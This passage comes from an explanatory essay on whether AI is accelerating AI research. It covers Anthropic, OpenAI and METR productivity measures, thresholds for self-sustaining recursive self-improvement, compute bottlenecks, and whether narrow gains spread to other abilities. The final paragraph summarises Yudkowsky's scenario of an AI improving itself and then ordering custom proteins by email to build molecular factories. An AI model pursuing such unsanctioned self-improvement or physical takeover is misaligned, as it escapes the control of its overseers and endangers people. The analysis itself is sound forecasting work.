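The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses a milestone closer to research. An "automated coder" is an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company without human programmers. Outsiders can't test whether an AI meets this definition, and most of the relevant evidence comes from the companies themselves.

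Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, and that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. A person may still have decided what the code should do, and an 800-line program can be worse than a 100-line one.

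Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a piece of work is a weaker standard than finishing it faster or better than a person would have.

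OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures suggest that the agents help, since a company would hardly spend that much on something useless, but they don't measure how much the agents help.

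One way to measure the speedup is to ask staff how much more they get done with AI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported between 1.4 and 2 times as much. People are bad at judging this, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower.

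Even a true fourfold gain might not meet another of Anthropic's tests, which is that AI has brought a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and computing most of the rest. If each input matters in proportion to its cost, researchers who get four times as much done on the same computers multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

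METR has tried to estimate what improvements in AI research cost. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that didn't work. It then let six AI models work on the March 2026 version, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun so far. The test was hard because the models started from a program that people had already improved many times, and METR stresses that its figure for the human cost is very uncertain. Still, comparing what the same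 improvement costs when AI agents make it and when people do is a more direct measure of research progress than counting lines of code.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team explain that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for research done without people. The two avoid the term and ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and computers stayed the same.

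I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. In these models it doesn't have to, because progress still slows down under full automation of research if *r* is below 1. Progress can also accelerate before automation is complete.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They take *r* to be 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain in capability is enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made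 its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point.

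At 9%, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48% instead of 100%. If the numbers of people and computers stayed fixed, each doubling would then take about 35% longer than the one before. The feedback would be valuable but not self-sustaining.

The estimate could easily be too high. It relies on the staff's own fourfold figure, and it treats a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in research. If engineers' work accounts for only a third of research effort, the 9% becomes about 3%.

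This average could also understate the current gain per point, because the gains were probably growing over the year or more it covers. If all of the fourfold improvement came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of nearly 20%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency has grown. If it has grown tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold is only about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. If the estimate of 2.5 times a year for the largest models is right, the threshold is about 18%. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That seems right, since the published estimates of this one input differ enough to change whether 9% is sufficient.

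Someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects a fizzle can each state the *r*, the gain per point and the generation time they believe in, and new data could prove either of them wrong. The laboratories have much of that data, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

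Some forecasts about AI research concern its speed, and others concern whether AI can do it alone. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided. Clark's forecast is compatible with the study's lower numbers, because an AI might build its successor at the ordinary pace.

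### Experiments and hardware

Better estimates of *r* won't settle the disagreement over whether a shortage of researchers or of computers holds research back. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A million AI researchers would have to share those computers. The shortage of computers would hardly matter if they could replace most experiments with better reasoning, but if each new idea still needed a large trial run, they would spend most of their time waiting for a computer.

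We can't tell from past growth which is true, because staff and computing power have risen together, each roughly doubling or tripling every year. In the scenario behind *r*, the number of researchers soars while computing power stays the same. One team tried to separate the two effects by looking at how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, so a laboratory could start by assigning AI labour instead of people, or by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

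Some software improvements may also help little without more hardware. There is good evidence that recent ones help large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals the amount of computing multiplied by either algorithm quality or the amount of computing, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they expected more computers every year and looked for ways to use them. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

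More capable AI can also earn the money to buy more chips. This second feedback loop is slower than the first and depends on power stations, investors and the people who live near data centres. Local opposition helped to stop at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Hardware is growing fast even without help from AI researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because chips give 1.5 times as much computing for the money, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. They note that nobody knows how this affects capability. Progress is steady if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and exponential if capability rises in proportion to effective compute. A long period of growth at the present rate could therefore matter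 as much as a short acceleration.

### Whether faster research spreads to other abilities

The other remaining disagreement is about how faster AI research would affect everything else. Chalmers distinguished the ability that reproduces itself from the abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, so AI research could keep speeding up while the rest of the economy did not.

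They think any acceleration in the near future is more likely to be narrow. Machines learn fastest in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and games. According to the laboratories' own reports, recent models generally beat people at optimising a program, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but still fail most of the time on complicated debugging.

The same unevenness could stop the acceleration within AI research itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one almost free cuts the total cost by almost half, and then progress stops until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The loop would pass the test if someone measured it halfway through the spurt.

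Progress in one narrow area might also spread suddenly to others. A system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

None of the measures in this dispute can show how far the gains will spread. The value of *r* describes how many researchers of a given ability the same computers can run. Time horizons and the Epoch index come from tasks that an examiner can score, which are the tasks where everyone already expects machines to do well. Evidence from the wider economy is scarce so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Companies are often slow to adopt new tools, however, so this result may reflect slow adoption more than what the machines can do.

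In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI first improves its own software and hardware. By the time the easy gains run out, it is clever enough to predict the structure of proteins, so it orders custom-made ones by email and uses them to build molecular factories. In reality, the ability to predict protein structures arrived years early and without the others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at it in 2020, but AlphaFold was a specialised program that could not improve itself or order proteins.
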